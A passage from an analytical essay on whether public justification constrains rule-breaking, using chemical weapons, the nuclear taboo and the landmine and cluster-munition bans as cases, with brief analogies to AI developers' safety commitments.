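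This complicates the first premise of the argument, that a commitment should be definite enough for outsiders to recognise a departure. A definite commitment also makes clear what it doesn't cover. A developer that promises to test every model "before release" can let its own staff use an untested one for months and still correctly say it has kept its word. A vaguer promise to test models "before anyone relies on them" would make that harder to say, but would leave more room to argue about what counts as relying. The best available answer is probably to combine a precise rule with a stated purpose, so that critics can appeal to the purpose when someone exploits the wording. Even then, the audience has to be willing to listen to such an appeal, and Búzás's cases suggest that technical legality can satisfy many people for a long time.

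### Whether audiences accept excuses

Survey experiments can measure this more directly. Morse and Pratt (2025), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, gave about 2,800 Americans two invented news stories, one about a country whose troops appeared to have invaded a neighbour and one about a government imprisoning its opponents. The stories varied at random in whether the accused government declined to comment, denied the act, admitted it and said the traditional rules were obsolete, or admitted it and pleaded special circumstances. In the invasion story, the plea was self-defence against countries that harbour terrorists. Some respondents then read a rebuttal from a United Nations expert body. Everyone rated four possible punishments, including economic penalties and support for the victims, and Morse and Pratt combined the ratings into a single score.

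Compared with no comment, a denial reduced the score by 0.16, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. A plea of special circumstances reduced it by 0.28, about 50 per cent more than the effect of a country's past record of obeying international law. Calling the rules obsolete had no statistically clear effect. A rebuttal by the United Nations completely cancelled the effect of the denial, but it reversed only about 0.1 of the 0.28 reduction from the plea of special circumstances, so most of the plea's benefit remained even after an official body had explicitly contradicted it.

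The reason may be that denials and excuses work differently. Denials made respondents less certain that the government was guilty, and evidence can restore that certainty. Excuses made them less outraged, and a statement from an expert body apparently does less to restore outrage. If the same holds for AI companies, independent monitors should be much better at catching concealment than at reducing excuses.

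Morse and Pratt repeated the experiment with 285 government officials, more than half of them American, and found a similar pattern. Officials from richer countries seemed more receptive to excuses and those from poorer countries to denials, but the sample was too small to confirm this difference. Only about 2 per cent of the roughly 22,000 people they contacted on LinkedIn took part, so the participants may not be typical officials.

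In an earlier experiment, *Strategies of Contestation*, Morse and Pratt (2022) asked 2,529 Americans to imagine that an expert body had found the United States in breach of a treaty on torture, trade or chemical weapons. Every kind of response they tested did better than silence. When the government apologised or recommitted itself to the treaty, the share of respondents who expected another violation fell from over 60 per cent to 45 per cent. When it attacked the treaty body or put national interests first, respondents thought it less likely to obey the rules in future, but more likely to look after its citizens (by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale) and more honest.

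Americans gave their own government quite a lot of credit for attacking the rules, but gave a foreign government no clear credit for doing so. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the contrast fits the idea that an actor will look for the audience that likes its reasons. In the earlier study, the government still did best when a later review found that it had not broken the treaty, though Morse and Pratt caution that respondents may have been rewarding it for being vindicated.

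In both experiments, an accused government generally gained by answering, which suggests that a demand for reasons may not restrain people by itself. Being asked for a reason hurts only an actor that has no good one to give, or whose answer someone can show to be false. These respondents were also reacting to a few sentences about an imaginary event, and they gave up nothing by supporting sanctions in a survey. The real *L* could be smaller than the surveys imply, or larger if a scandal runs for months.

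Neither study observed the people who decide whether to break a rule. Psychologists have come closer by telling participants in experiments that they will have to justify their choices. A 1999 review of this work by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically if they learn, before making up their minds, that they will have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. People tend to say what the audience wants to hear if they know what that is, and to defend their choice more stubbornly if they have already made it. This is a decent argument for making developers publish their reasons before a training run. But most participants were individuals in laboratories, whereas a company can hire someone else to write the justification.

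### Promising what one would have done anyway

Realists, who explain what states do by their power and interests, have a more basic objection. They think governments promise what they already meant to do, so the promises aren't the reason they comply. Morse and Pratt note one form of this view, in which powerful countries write laws that suit them and break those laws once their interests change. In 1996, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom put forward a version that many non-realists accept. Replying to the Chayeses, they argued that compliance with treaties is high mainly because most treaties require little more than governments would have done anyway. Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner extended this kind of scepticism to much of international law in *The Limits of International Law* (2005).

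If the objection is right, comparing signatories with non-signatories will mislead. Suppose 60 of 100 companies would test their models carefully with or without a pledge, and 40 would not. Fifty of the careful companies and five of the careless ones sign a pledge to test, but none of them changes its conduct. The comparison would still show that 91 per cent of signatories test carefully, against 22 per cent of non-signatories.

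Researchers had a long argument of this kind about the International Monetary Fund, whose members can accept a duty not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that accepted the duty imposed fewer restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that governments tended to accept it when they were already in a position to comply, and that most of the apparent effect disappeared once she accounted for this. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared governments that accepted the duty with previously similar ones that did not, and still found an effect. Statistical corrections can reduce the problem, but they only account for differences that researchers have measured.

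The most useful cases are those in which a promise was easy to make and later became hard to keep. European enlargement is one, because the leaders who praised an open Europe in the 1960s did not expect to make sacrifices for it. Even there, a realist can object that Germany wanted stable neighbours to its east anyway. For AI, this objection is strongest when a company promises tests that it was already running. It is weaker when a company sets a capability threshold years before it has a model that can cross it. The company may well have been sincere when it set the threshold, but the question is whether that commitment affects what it does once competitors are close behind and the model is ready to train.

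## Chemical weapons: a prohibition that violators deny rather than defend

Governments first promised not to use poison gas in 1899, when they agreed at a peace conference in The Hague not to fire shells designed only to spread asphyxiating gas. Nobody had yet developed such a shell, and Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not expect it to matter. The ban applied only in wars among the governments that accepted it.

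In April 1915 German troops at Ypres released chlorine from cylinders rather than shells, so they could claim to have kept to the wording of the declaration. But Germany also defended gas itself, as no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery. Both sides were soon using gas.

After the First World War, chemical companies and gas warfare departments in the United States and Britain exaggerated the danger of future gas attacks, hoping to win tariffs and protect their budgets, but they frightened people into wanting a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed an absolute ban on first use anyway. Delegates agreed, partly because they thought they were only repeating the promise made in the Hague declaration of 1899. Their treaty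 never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Price and Tannenwald doubt that governments would have agreed to any of this without the Hague declaration, which had seemed unimportant.

The Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas in war but not its manufacture or storage, and it set up no inspectors or penalties. Britain, France and many others joined with reservations that released them if an enemy used gas first or had not joined, so retaliation was an accepted excuse from the start. The United States signed but did not ratify until 1975. In the 1920s a politician could still argue openly that gas was the humane choice. During the original Senate debate, David Reed of Pennsylvania objected that American troops would have to stab and shoot "savage" enemies whom they could otherwise have blinded for an hour and disarmed.

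### Arguing for gas in the Second World War

No army used gas on European battlefields in the Second World War, although Germany murdered people with it in its camps and Japan used it in China. Several leaders did consider it. In June 1940, when Britain expected an invasion, the head of the army, Sir John Dill, proposed using gas against German troops on the beaches. One of his staff objected that some of the staff would begin to wonder whether it mattered which side won. Churchill supported Dill, and Britain prepared to use gas.

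In July 1944, while German flying bombs were hitting London, Churchill asked his military planners for a cold-blooded assessment of whether using poison gas would help Britain. He thought moral objections were absurd because everyone had used gas in the previous war. The planners advised against it, mainly because Germany could retaliate and gas might slow the Allied advance. Churchill was unconvinced, but replied that he could not oppose both the clergy and the military at the same time.

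In May 1945 George Marshall, the American army chief, raised the idea of using gas against Japanese troops holding out on Pacific islands. He argued that gas was no less humane than phosphorus or flame-throwers. According to the official record of the meeting, public opinion would also need attention. Marshall's comparison shows that the burden of justification fell on gas. American forces were already using flame-throwers, and had burned much of Tokyo that March, without anyone having to show that fire was as humane as gas.

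Ordinary soldiers made a similar distinction. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) analyses a 1944 survey of enlisted American troops in Hawaii, in which 24 per cent favoured using gas on Japan first and another 67 per cent favoured it only in retaliation, which the Geneva Protocol's reservations allowed. Soldiers who had been exposed to tear gas in training were less supportive of using gas.

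### The burden of proof on nuclear weapons

Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, makes a similar claim about American decisions on nuclear weapons, measuring the norm's strength over time by who bore the burden of justification. In 1945 the burden fell on the few officials who doubted that the United States should use the bomb, and they had no argument strong enough to stop it. By the Korean War the burden had begun to shift. A State Department official warned in November 1950 that an atomic attack might achieve the same military results as a conventional one but do far more damage to world opinion, which saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". When President Truman let slip that month that its use was under consideration, the British prime minister hurried to Washington.

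The best evidence comes from people who resented the constraint. In March 1953 President Eisenhower told the National Security Council that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained about spending vast sums on weapons the government could not use. Both were speaking privately to advisers, so they were not trying to impress the public. Tannenwald expects the burden of justification to grow as treaties create more places where a government would have to defend a nuclear attack.

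The Korean War does not show that the norm would have held, however. In May 1953 the Council approved a contingency plan for atomic attacks on China if peace talks failed, but a truce came first. Tannenwald accepts that non-use depended partly on China's decision to agree to the truce, and argues only that the taboo prevented a casual resort to the bomb and so gained time.

### Fear of retaliation, unreadiness and military culture

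Most historians of gas in the Second World War say it was not used because each side threatened to retaliate, governments and publics found it abhorrent, and armies were not ready to use it. In Europe, fear of retaliation alone may have been enough. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its leaders wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too, and Allied bombers could reach German cities. The European case is therefore poor evidence for the norm under the test set out earlier, which says that no rival explanation should be sufficient.

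The Pacific war is a better test of the prohibition. Price and Tannenwald say that the United States faced no threat of retaliation there and that gas would have been enormously effective against troops in caves and tunnels. The claim about retaliation is a little too strong for most of the war, since Germany could have retaliated by gassing Britain, and Japan by using more gas in China. After Germany surrendered, the main danger of retaliation was gone and American stocks were large. The United States still did not use gas, but it had only three months to decide before Japan surrendered.

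Price and Tannenwald also list later wars in which one side could have used gas without fear of retaliation in kind, including Korea, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Korea and Vietnam are weaker examples of restraint than they first appear. According to Tannenwald, the 1953 plan for Korea would have begun with mustard gas, to drive Chinese soldiers out of their trenches so that they could be targeted with atomic weapons. In Vietnam the United States used tear gas on a large scale and argued that the Geneva Protocol did not cover it.

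Unreadiness is a weaker explanation for the non-use of gas than it seems. Britain had little gas in June 1940 and planned to use it anyway. Price and Tannenwald add that armies were unready in large part because the stigma attached to gas had kept them from adopting it as a standard weapon.

Legro's *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* poses a more serious challenge, explaining restraint by each military's settled beliefs about how to fight. Germany's army believed in fast offensives, which gas would slow down, and few senior officers on either side wanted to use it. Legro compares gas with submarine warfare. International rules also forbade sinking merchant ships without warning, and Germany had accepted them in 1936, but its navy believed in submarine attacks on trade and the rules soon collapsed. Since the same governments kept one set of rules and broke another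 in the same war, the mere existence of a rule cannot explain the restraint.

Price and Tannenwald reply that armies often resist new weapons but seldom give them up altogether, and that the stigma made the resistance to gas decisive. That is plausible but hard to test, because both accounts predict a reluctant army. Cases where commanders wanted gas and political leaders had to decide could distinguish the two accounts. Dill's request supports neither very well, since a soldier asked for gas and a politician agreed. Marshall's supports Price and Tannenwald somewhat more, because the army's chief was in favour and public opinion was one of the obstacles. The norm probably helped keep gas out of ordinary military planning between the wars, which mattered a great deal, but there is less evidence that it would have stopped a desperate government.

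### Ethiopia, Iraq and Syria

Italy had ratified the Geneva Protocol before its aircraft began attacking Ethiopians with mustard gas in December 1935. It both denied using the gas and excused it as a reprisal for atrocities against captured Italians. Italian officials also argued that Ethiopia had shown itself unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation. The League of Nations had already imposed sanctions over the invasion but added none for the gas. It never cut off Italy's oil, and it lifted the sanctions in July 1936, after Italy had won. The Italian defence ministry did not formally admit the use of gas until 1996.

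Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran from 1983 and denied it for years. United Nations investigators confirmed the attacks, and the Security Council condemned Iraq by name in 1986. On 16 March 1988, Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja, an Iraqi Kurdish town that Iranian-backed forces had just taken, killing up to 5,000 people, mostly civilians. American officials suggested that Iran shared the blame. That May, the Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons in the war without naming Iraq.

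In July 1988 the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, finally admitted that Iraq had used gas. Iraq said it supported the general rule against chemical weapons but had a right to defend its territory. Aziz also told his questioners that they lived on a civilised and peaceful continent, where people saw these things differently. The United States Senate voted for sanctions that September, but the Reagan administration opposed them and they never became law. Iraq faced very few consequences for using gas until its government fell for other reasons.

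The consequences for a violator have depended heavily on whom it attacks. *Chemical Weapons and the Hierarchy of Victims* (Horschig and Tezcür, 2021) begins with the 2018 attempt by Russian agents to kill the former spy Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent in Salisbury. A local woman later died. Russia denied involvement, and more than twenty countries expelled over a hundred of its diplomats. This was a stronger diplomatic response than Iraq had faced over Halabja.

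Syria faced the strongest reaction of the three governments. In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The American estimate was more than 1,400. The Syrian government blamed the rebels. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria avoided them by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans possession as well as use. It then gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Price (2013) notes in *The World's Red Line* that gas had provoked a response that more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not.

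The attacks continued. According to The Algemeiner's *Syrian Air Force Behind Chemical Attacks, Investigation Team Finds* (2020), investigators concluded that the air force had dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017 and chlorine on a hospital there. Syria and Russia accused insurgents of staging such attacks. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in April 2017, and struck again with Britain and France after a chlorine attack on Douma in 2018. Neither round of strikes came close to threatening the government's survival. Within about a day of the Douma attack, the rebels there agreed to leave. In 2021 the other members of the convention suspended Syria's voting rights.

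The treaty's inspectors, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), have learned much more since rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Their latest report to name a culprit, OPCW (2026), concerns an attack on Kafr Zeita in October 2016. According to EEAS's *Syria* (2026), a statement from the European Union's diplomatic service, investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder, injuring 35 named people. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that inspectors found hidden munitions in May, including rockets of the type used in Ghouta. Assad's government had therefore kept part of the arsenal it claimed to have given up. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that the new authorities had destroyed 42 aerial bombs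 by September, the first such destruction since 2014.

Other recent allegations are less settled. Euronews' *Investigation alleges chemical weapons use in Sudan* (2026) concerns a separate investigation, not an OPCW finding.

### What a denial is worth

Two months after the Ghouta attack, Price (2013) argued that it was strengthening the norm, partly because both sides denied responsibility and so accepted that no government wanting international respect could use gas. In an interview for BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Price made the same point about earlier users who would not admit to using chemical weapons.

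Denials are limited evidence of a strong norm, because lying is easy and governments also deny assassinations, cyberattacks and bribes. A denial shows that the government expects to lose more by admitting the act than by denying it, but both losses could be small. In the earlier model, a denial suggests that *e*, the chance of an accepted excuse, is low. It reveals little about *L*, the loss when an excuse fails, and the government is also trying to reduce *d*, the chance of being caught.

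Comparisons are more informative than any single denial. Syria openly bombed rebel towns and defended this as fighting terrorism, so its denials of gas attacks were not just part of a habit of denying attacks. Germany in 1915 and Senator Reed in the 1920s argued that gas was no worse than other weapons, or was better. Italy and Iraq could have benefited from the same argument later, but did not use it. They disputed whether the rule protected their particular enemy or allowed for their particular emergency, but did not challenge the rule itself. This is good evidence that defending gas as an acceptable weapon had become useless as a justification, even though the gas attacks went ahead.

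Having to deny an attack can also limit it. A government that denies having gas cannot openly threaten anyone with it, and has a reason to choose weapons that are hard to trace. After 2014, the Syrian government relied mostly on chlorine, a common industrial chemical that kills far fewer people than sarin. But the government killed many more people with ordinary bombs, and the attention to gas may have made bombing seem more acceptable. Tannenwald suggests that the nuclear taboo can have the same side effect, by shielding other weapons from criticism.

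Hiding a departure is one of the four ways a norm can fail, and how well it works depends on who can expose it. In Morse and Pratt's experiment, a rebuttal from an expert body cancelled the benefit of a denial. Syria had an ally, Russia, that could obstruct such a body. A joint inquiry by the United Nations and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack in April 2017. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* recounts how Russia then vetoed the inquiry and OPCW members created their own team to identify perpetrators. That team did not report on Kafr Zeita until 2026, when the government it blamed no longer existed. An AI developer that denies crossing a capability threshold is even harder to expose than Syria was if it holds the only test results.

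### Public approval of chemical strikes

Survey experiments show how much support a government might lose by openly choosing gas. In 2021 researchers described an imaginary war with North Korea to 2,138 Americans and Britons and randomly varied the kind of strike a commander proposed. Conventional bombing was approved by 43 per cent, a nuclear strike by 21 per cent and a chemical strike by 14 per cent. Support for the chemical strike was therefore about two-thirds lower than for conventional bombing. Respondents were more averse to the chemical strike than to the nuclear one, even though they expected the nuclear strike to kill more civilians.

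In a follow-up survey of 596 people, most thought chemical and nuclear weapons were equally unethical. But 60 per cent associated nuclear weapons more with modern, powerful countries, while only 6 per cent associated chemical weapons more with such countries. Respondents tended to associate chemical weapons with terrorists and "rogue states". This fits Price and Tannenwald's view that the norm is partly about which countries count as civilised, a distinction that Italy used against Ethiopia.

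*How moral foundations shape public approval of nuclear, chemical, and conventional strikes* (Smetana and Vranka, 2021) also found the public more averse to chemical strikes than to nuclear or conventional ones. But in the 2026 American experiment that Herzog describes, which held casualties and effectiveness constant, people approved of nuclear weapons less than biological or chemical ones. It is therefore unclear which weapon people find worst, but in all of these experiments they approved of chemical strikes much less than conventional ones. The experiments are a weaker guide to what leaders would approve, since *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf) found substantial differences between elites and the public.

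## Landmines: making governments prove the need for a weapon

An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or catches a tripwire, whether that person is a soldier or a farmer. Until the early 1990s, armies treated these mines as ordinary equipment, without the stigma of gas, and defence ministers rarely had to explain why their armies owned them. In December 1997, 122 governments signed a treaty in Ottawa to give them up completely. Campaigners achieved this largely by asking governments why they needed the mines and showing that their reasons were weak. Five of the countries that joined the treaty have since left because they now think they can justify having the mines.

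### Price's four steps

Richard Price set out how the campaign worked in a 1998 article, "Reversing the Gun Sights", which describes four things the campaigners did.

Campaigners began by making mines a public issue. Surgeons in Cambodia, Afghanistan and Angola were amputating the legs of people who had stepped on mines long after the fighting had moved on, but few people elsewhere knew. The Red Cross estimated that mines killed or maimed about 2,000 people a month, which campaigners restated as one victim roughly every twenty minutes. Governments had regarded mines as a technical matter, with rules about how to lay and map them, but the casualty figures made them look more like an epidemic.

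The campaigners also built networks. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and by 1997 it had more than a thousand member groups. It had allies inside governments too. In the United States, Senator Patrick Leahy got Congress to suspend exports of the mines in 1992, and in Canada the foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, advocated a ban. Officials who already disliked mines could use the campaign's information to argue against their own defence ministries.

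Price calls the next step "grafting", which means attaching a new norm to one that people already accept. The laws of war have long prohibited weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians or that cause needless suffering, and campaigners argued that mines do both. They also compared mines with poison gas, which governments had just agreed to abolish in the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. An official who supported that treaty then had to explain why mines were different.

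Finally, the campaigners reversed the burden of proof by repeatedly asking governments to say publicly why they needed mines, and then disputing the answers. Price likens this to Socratic questioning. It depended on the campaign's earlier work, because a ministry can ignore a charity's question about an obscure weapon, but this is harder once voters have seen the amputees and the foreign minister is asking too.

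### Whether mines had ever decided a war

In March 1996, the International Committee of the Red Cross published *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, a study written mainly by Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who had worked on mine clearance for the United Nations. Blagden examined 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which antipersonnel mines had played a major role in the outcome.

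The study also compared military doctrine with practice. Doctrine required soldiers to map and mark their minefields and to keep them under observation and fire. Armies under pressure seldom managed this, so their mines often injured their own troops and blocked their own routes of advance. Long border minefields were expensive to maintain and did little to stop a determined enemy unless troops watched them constantly. More than fifty serving and retired officers from 19 countries endorsed the study's conclusions.

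Until then, a defence ministry could reply to the Red Cross that doctors did not understand war. Now soldiers were disputing the military case for mines. In April 1996, fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, published an open letter calling a ban militarily responsible. A ministry that wanted to keep its mines had to describe a battle won because of them, or a war plan that would fail without them.

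The Red Cross had set a demanding standard, since very few individual weapons determine the outcome of a war. Barbed wire would probably fail the same test. A minefield that delays an attack by an hour is useful to the people under attack, but its effect would hardly show up in a study of who won and lost. The study therefore showed that the evidence for mines' importance was thin, not that mines were useless. By 1996 many governments treated thin evidence as a reason to ban the weapon, whereas ten years earlier it would have favoured the armies, because nobody then expected them to prove that they needed mines.

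### Figures that were probably too high

Price admits that some of the campaign's figures may have been much too high. The most famous was the number of mines in the ground. When the campaign won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997, the prize committee put the number at probably more than a hundred million, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The American State Department had published similar estimates but cut its figure to between 60 and 70 million in 1998. An early estimate for Mozambique was two million mines. When clearance there ended in 2015, the HALO Trust, a British charity that did about four-fifths of the work, had removed some 171,000.

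The errors weaken the first of Price's steps, because campaigners won some of the public's attention with incorrect numbers. But they matter much less to the reversal of the burden of proof. A defence ministry had to explain what mines were for, whether Mozambique contained two million of them or two hundred thousand. The casualty estimates were also more reliable than the estimates of how many mines there were, because the Red Cross ran hospitals that treated the victims.

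When campaigners use inflated figures, opponents can expose them and then demand proof of everything else the campaigners say. This happened little, if at all, in the 1990s, probably because governments and the United Nations had published many of the same figures. A campaign that relied on its own estimates would not have had this protection.

### From fifty governments to 122

The United Nations conference on conventional weapons worked by consensus, so governments that wanted to keep mines could block a ban. In May 1996 it agreed only to modest new restrictions. That October, Axworthy hosted 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa. At the end of the meeting, he invited them to come back in fourteen months and sign a complete ban, which would mean negotiating it outside the United Nations system.

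By May 1997 about 60 governments, roughly a third of all states, supported a ban. Britain's new Labour government came out in favour that month. In June, 97 governments signed a declaration in Brussels committing them to finish the treaty that year, and in September negotiators agreed the text in Oslo. On 3 and 4 December, 122 governments signed it, about twice as many as had supported a ban in May. The treaty took effect in March 1999.

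Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, argues that the early stages of this cascade were driven by some governments' desire to be seen as leaders, which campaigners rewarded with praise. Finnemore and Sikkink would instead expect peer pressure on reluctant governments to drive it. On Petrova's account, the opposition of the United States, Russia and China helped the treaty because it gave smaller countries a chance to lead.

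If Petrova is right, the signatures are weaker evidence for the burden of justification than they seem, because a government could sign for praise and still have reasons to keep its mines. Canada destroyed all 92,551 of its stockpiled mines in 1997, but it has no hostile neighbour on land and probably gave up little. The two explanations may apply to different people. Demands for justification help explain why defence ministries lost the argument inside their own governments, while the prospect of praise explains why foreign ministers moved so quickly.

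### Britain changes sides on cluster munitions

Reversing its position on cluster munitions was harder for Britain because its forces had used them in Kosovo in 1999 and in Iraq in 2003. Petrova's 2016 article, "Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement", explains how Britain went from resisting a ban to championing one.

The British government said it took protecting civilians seriously, so campaigners asked what it had done to find out whether its weapons harmed civilians. In March 2007 the government offered, as a compromise, to withdraw its "dumb" cluster munitions at once but keep newer ones, including an artillery shell whose bomblets were supposed to destroy themselves if they failed to explode. British tests had put the bomblets' failure rate at about 2 per cent. Researchers working with a Norwegian charity then studied bomblets of the same type that Israel had fired into southern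 Lebanon in 2006, and found that about 10 per cent had failed. Because the government had defended the shell as reliable, it now had to answer this evidence.

The other half of the explanation, the "enticement" in Petrova's title, is that campaigners and friendly governments offered Britain credit for leading as well as blame for obstructing. At the final negotiations in Dublin in May 2008, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would give up all its cluster munitions, which made agreement on the treaty much easier. In *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, Petrova (2018) argues more generally that campaigners moved decisions about weapons from closed military circles into public debate.

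This case comes fairly close to meeting the test for changed conduct. Britain gave up weapons that its armed forces wanted to keep after its stated reason for keeping them had been publicly discredited. Brown may also have wanted a diplomatic success, but he would have wanted one regardless of the evidence from Lebanon.

### The United States outside the treaty

At Oslo in 1997, American negotiators asked for an exception for Korea and for a right to withdraw from the treaty in wartime. The other governments refused both, and President Clinton declined to sign, citing the safety of American troops. He accepted that the mines should eventually be eliminated, and in 1998 he set a goal of joining by 2006 if the military could find alternatives. President George W. Bush dropped that goal in 2004. In 2014, President Obama announced that the United States would stop producing and acquiring the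 mines, and would stop using them outside the Korean Peninsula.

Bower's *Entrapping Gulliver* attributes the 2014 decision to some 25 years of rhetorical entrapment. Campaigners and their allies in American politics drew officials into repeated debates about the harm mines do, and successive administrations gradually adjusted policy to reduce the criticism. By 2014 the United States had adopted almost the entire ban without joining the treaty, despite long-standing opposition from the military.

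In an earlier article, "Norms without the Great Powers" (2015), Bower argued that a treaty can change what is expected even of powerful states that stay outside it. The wider record gives this some support. More than fifty countries once produced antipersonnel mines, but by the early 2020s campaigners counted about a dozen producers or possible producers. Open trade between governments had almost stopped.

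American conduct on the battlefield is weaker evidence than American policy. For three decades after the Gulf War, the only known American use was a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. But Congress's audit office reported that year that American forces had scattered about 118,000 mines in the Gulf War, and that the military's records contained no evidence that the mines had affected the enemy. Some commanders had avoided using mines for fear of hitting their own troops or slowing them down. After that experience, the military might well have left its mines in storage even without a norm.

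The policy has also been easy to reverse. In January 2020 the first Trump administration ended Obama's restrictions, and its spokeswoman said the restrictions could put American forces at a "severe disadvantage", according to Good Morning America's *Trump administration eases Obama-era restrictions*. The new policy still limited the mines to exceptional circumstances and, according to Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy*, required them to be of a type that self-destructs within 30 days. The administration evidently thought it had to answer the objection about civilians.

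President Biden restored the limits in 2022, citing the harm to civilians and especially children. Two years later, according to Common Dreams, he approved supplying mines to Ukraine, which had promised under the treaty never to acquire them. American officials said that Russia had begun to attack with soldiers on foot, and that these mines would become inert when their batteries ran down. The treaty's members were holding a conference in Cambodia at the time, and mine survivors there joined a protest against the decision.

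A memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 2 December 2025 contained less of this kind of reassurance. It described mines as a "force multiplier" that would let American troops fight larger enemy forces with fewer people and munitions. The Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon* reports that Hegseth asked for a new policy within 90 days, with no geographic limits on using the mines. The article, originally from the *Washington Post*, describes the memo as previously unreported.

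Since 2004, every change of party in the White House has eventually brought a change in landmine policy. Each president seems to have addressed the part of the public that would accept his reasons. Entrapment is hard to sustain when two domestic audiences want different things.

### Five governments leave

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed more freedom to choose how to defend the region. Finland announced in April that it would leave too. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect that December, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament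 treaty. Global Rift counts 162 remaining members.

United Nations officials and many of the treaty's other members criticised the withdrawals, but there was very little opposition at home: Lithuania's parliament voted to leave by 107 to 0, Estonia's by 81 to 1 and Finland's by 157 to 18. The NATO allies whose help these countries would need in a war did not penalise them for the decision. In Morse and Pratt's experiments, pleading special circumstances kept most of its benefit even after an expert body rebutted the plea, which suggests why the criticism achieved so little.

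The war in Ukraine had made the military argument more credible. In 2023 dense Russian minefields badly slowed a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and Russian troops had often mixed antipersonnel mines with anti-vehicle ones to stop soldiers from clearing them on foot. Advocates in several European countries concluded that antipersonnel mines had had "an enormous battlefield effect". *Withdrawal symptoms*, an opinion essay that quotes this phrase, treats the claim as a sweeping one and says that Finland's politicians decided to leave against the advice of their own defence forces. (Finland's chief of defence had, however, publicly called for a debate on bringing the mines back in 2024.)

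The treaty never prohibited anti-vehicle mines, and in 2023 artillery, helicopters and drones also covered Russia's minefields, so it is hard to tell how much the antipersonnel mines added. The evidence is inconclusive, as it was in 1996, but in eastern Europe the burden of proof has shifted. The Red Cross study had put the burden on armies to show that they needed mines. Now supporters of the ban have to show that a country facing Russia can do without them.

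This is a weakness in any norm that depends partly on the claim that the forbidden thing is not much use. Opponents of gas never had to pretend that it was ineffective. The case against mines relied more heavily on their limited usefulness, and a new war could overturn it. (The AI developer's excuse that a dangerous rival is catching up has much the same form.)

Finland's history suggests that the norm had limited power to restrain a government with a real use for landmines. Finland stayed out of the treaty until 2012 because it had a border of some 1,300 kilometres with Russia to defend. After joining, it destroyed about a million mines. Overton (2026), in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*, criticises a plan to acquire about as many again. A realist would say that Finland kept its promise while doing so required little sacrifice, and it is hard to disagree.

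Norway also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it has stayed in the treaty, which complicates that reading by showing that a Russian threat did not automatically lead governments to leave. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, regretted Finland's decision and warned that weakening the stigma would make it easier for others to use mines again. Norway did have less to gain from mines, because its border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long, and more to lose from abandoning its position, because it had led the original campaign.

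Unlike Syria, which hid its chemical weapons, the departing governments gave public reasons, put the question to their parliaments and waited out the treaty's required six months' notice. Estonia said it had no current plans to develop, stockpile or use the mines. The mechanism failed if audiences accepted the governments' reasons without testing them, but not if a government left for a good enough reason. The parliamentary votes were lopsided enough to suggest that few members pressed for the sort of detailed military case that the Red Cross had demanded.

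### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not leave in the same way. Under the treaty, if a country is at war when its six months' notice runs out, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war ends. The negotiators at Oslo had in effect ruled out Ukraine's excuse in advance, as they had when they refused the American request for a right to withdraw in wartime.

Researchers reported that thousands of small blast mines had landed around the town of Izium in 2022, apparently from Ukrainian rockets. Ukraine's defence ministry replied that it could not discuss which weapons it used until the war was over. *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (The Star, 2025) reports that Ukraine announced on 29 June 2025 that it was withdrawing from the treaty. Ukraine later told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war. UN News (2025) describes signs of new Ukrainian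 mine use in 2024 and 2025, including mines that drones appear to have dropped.

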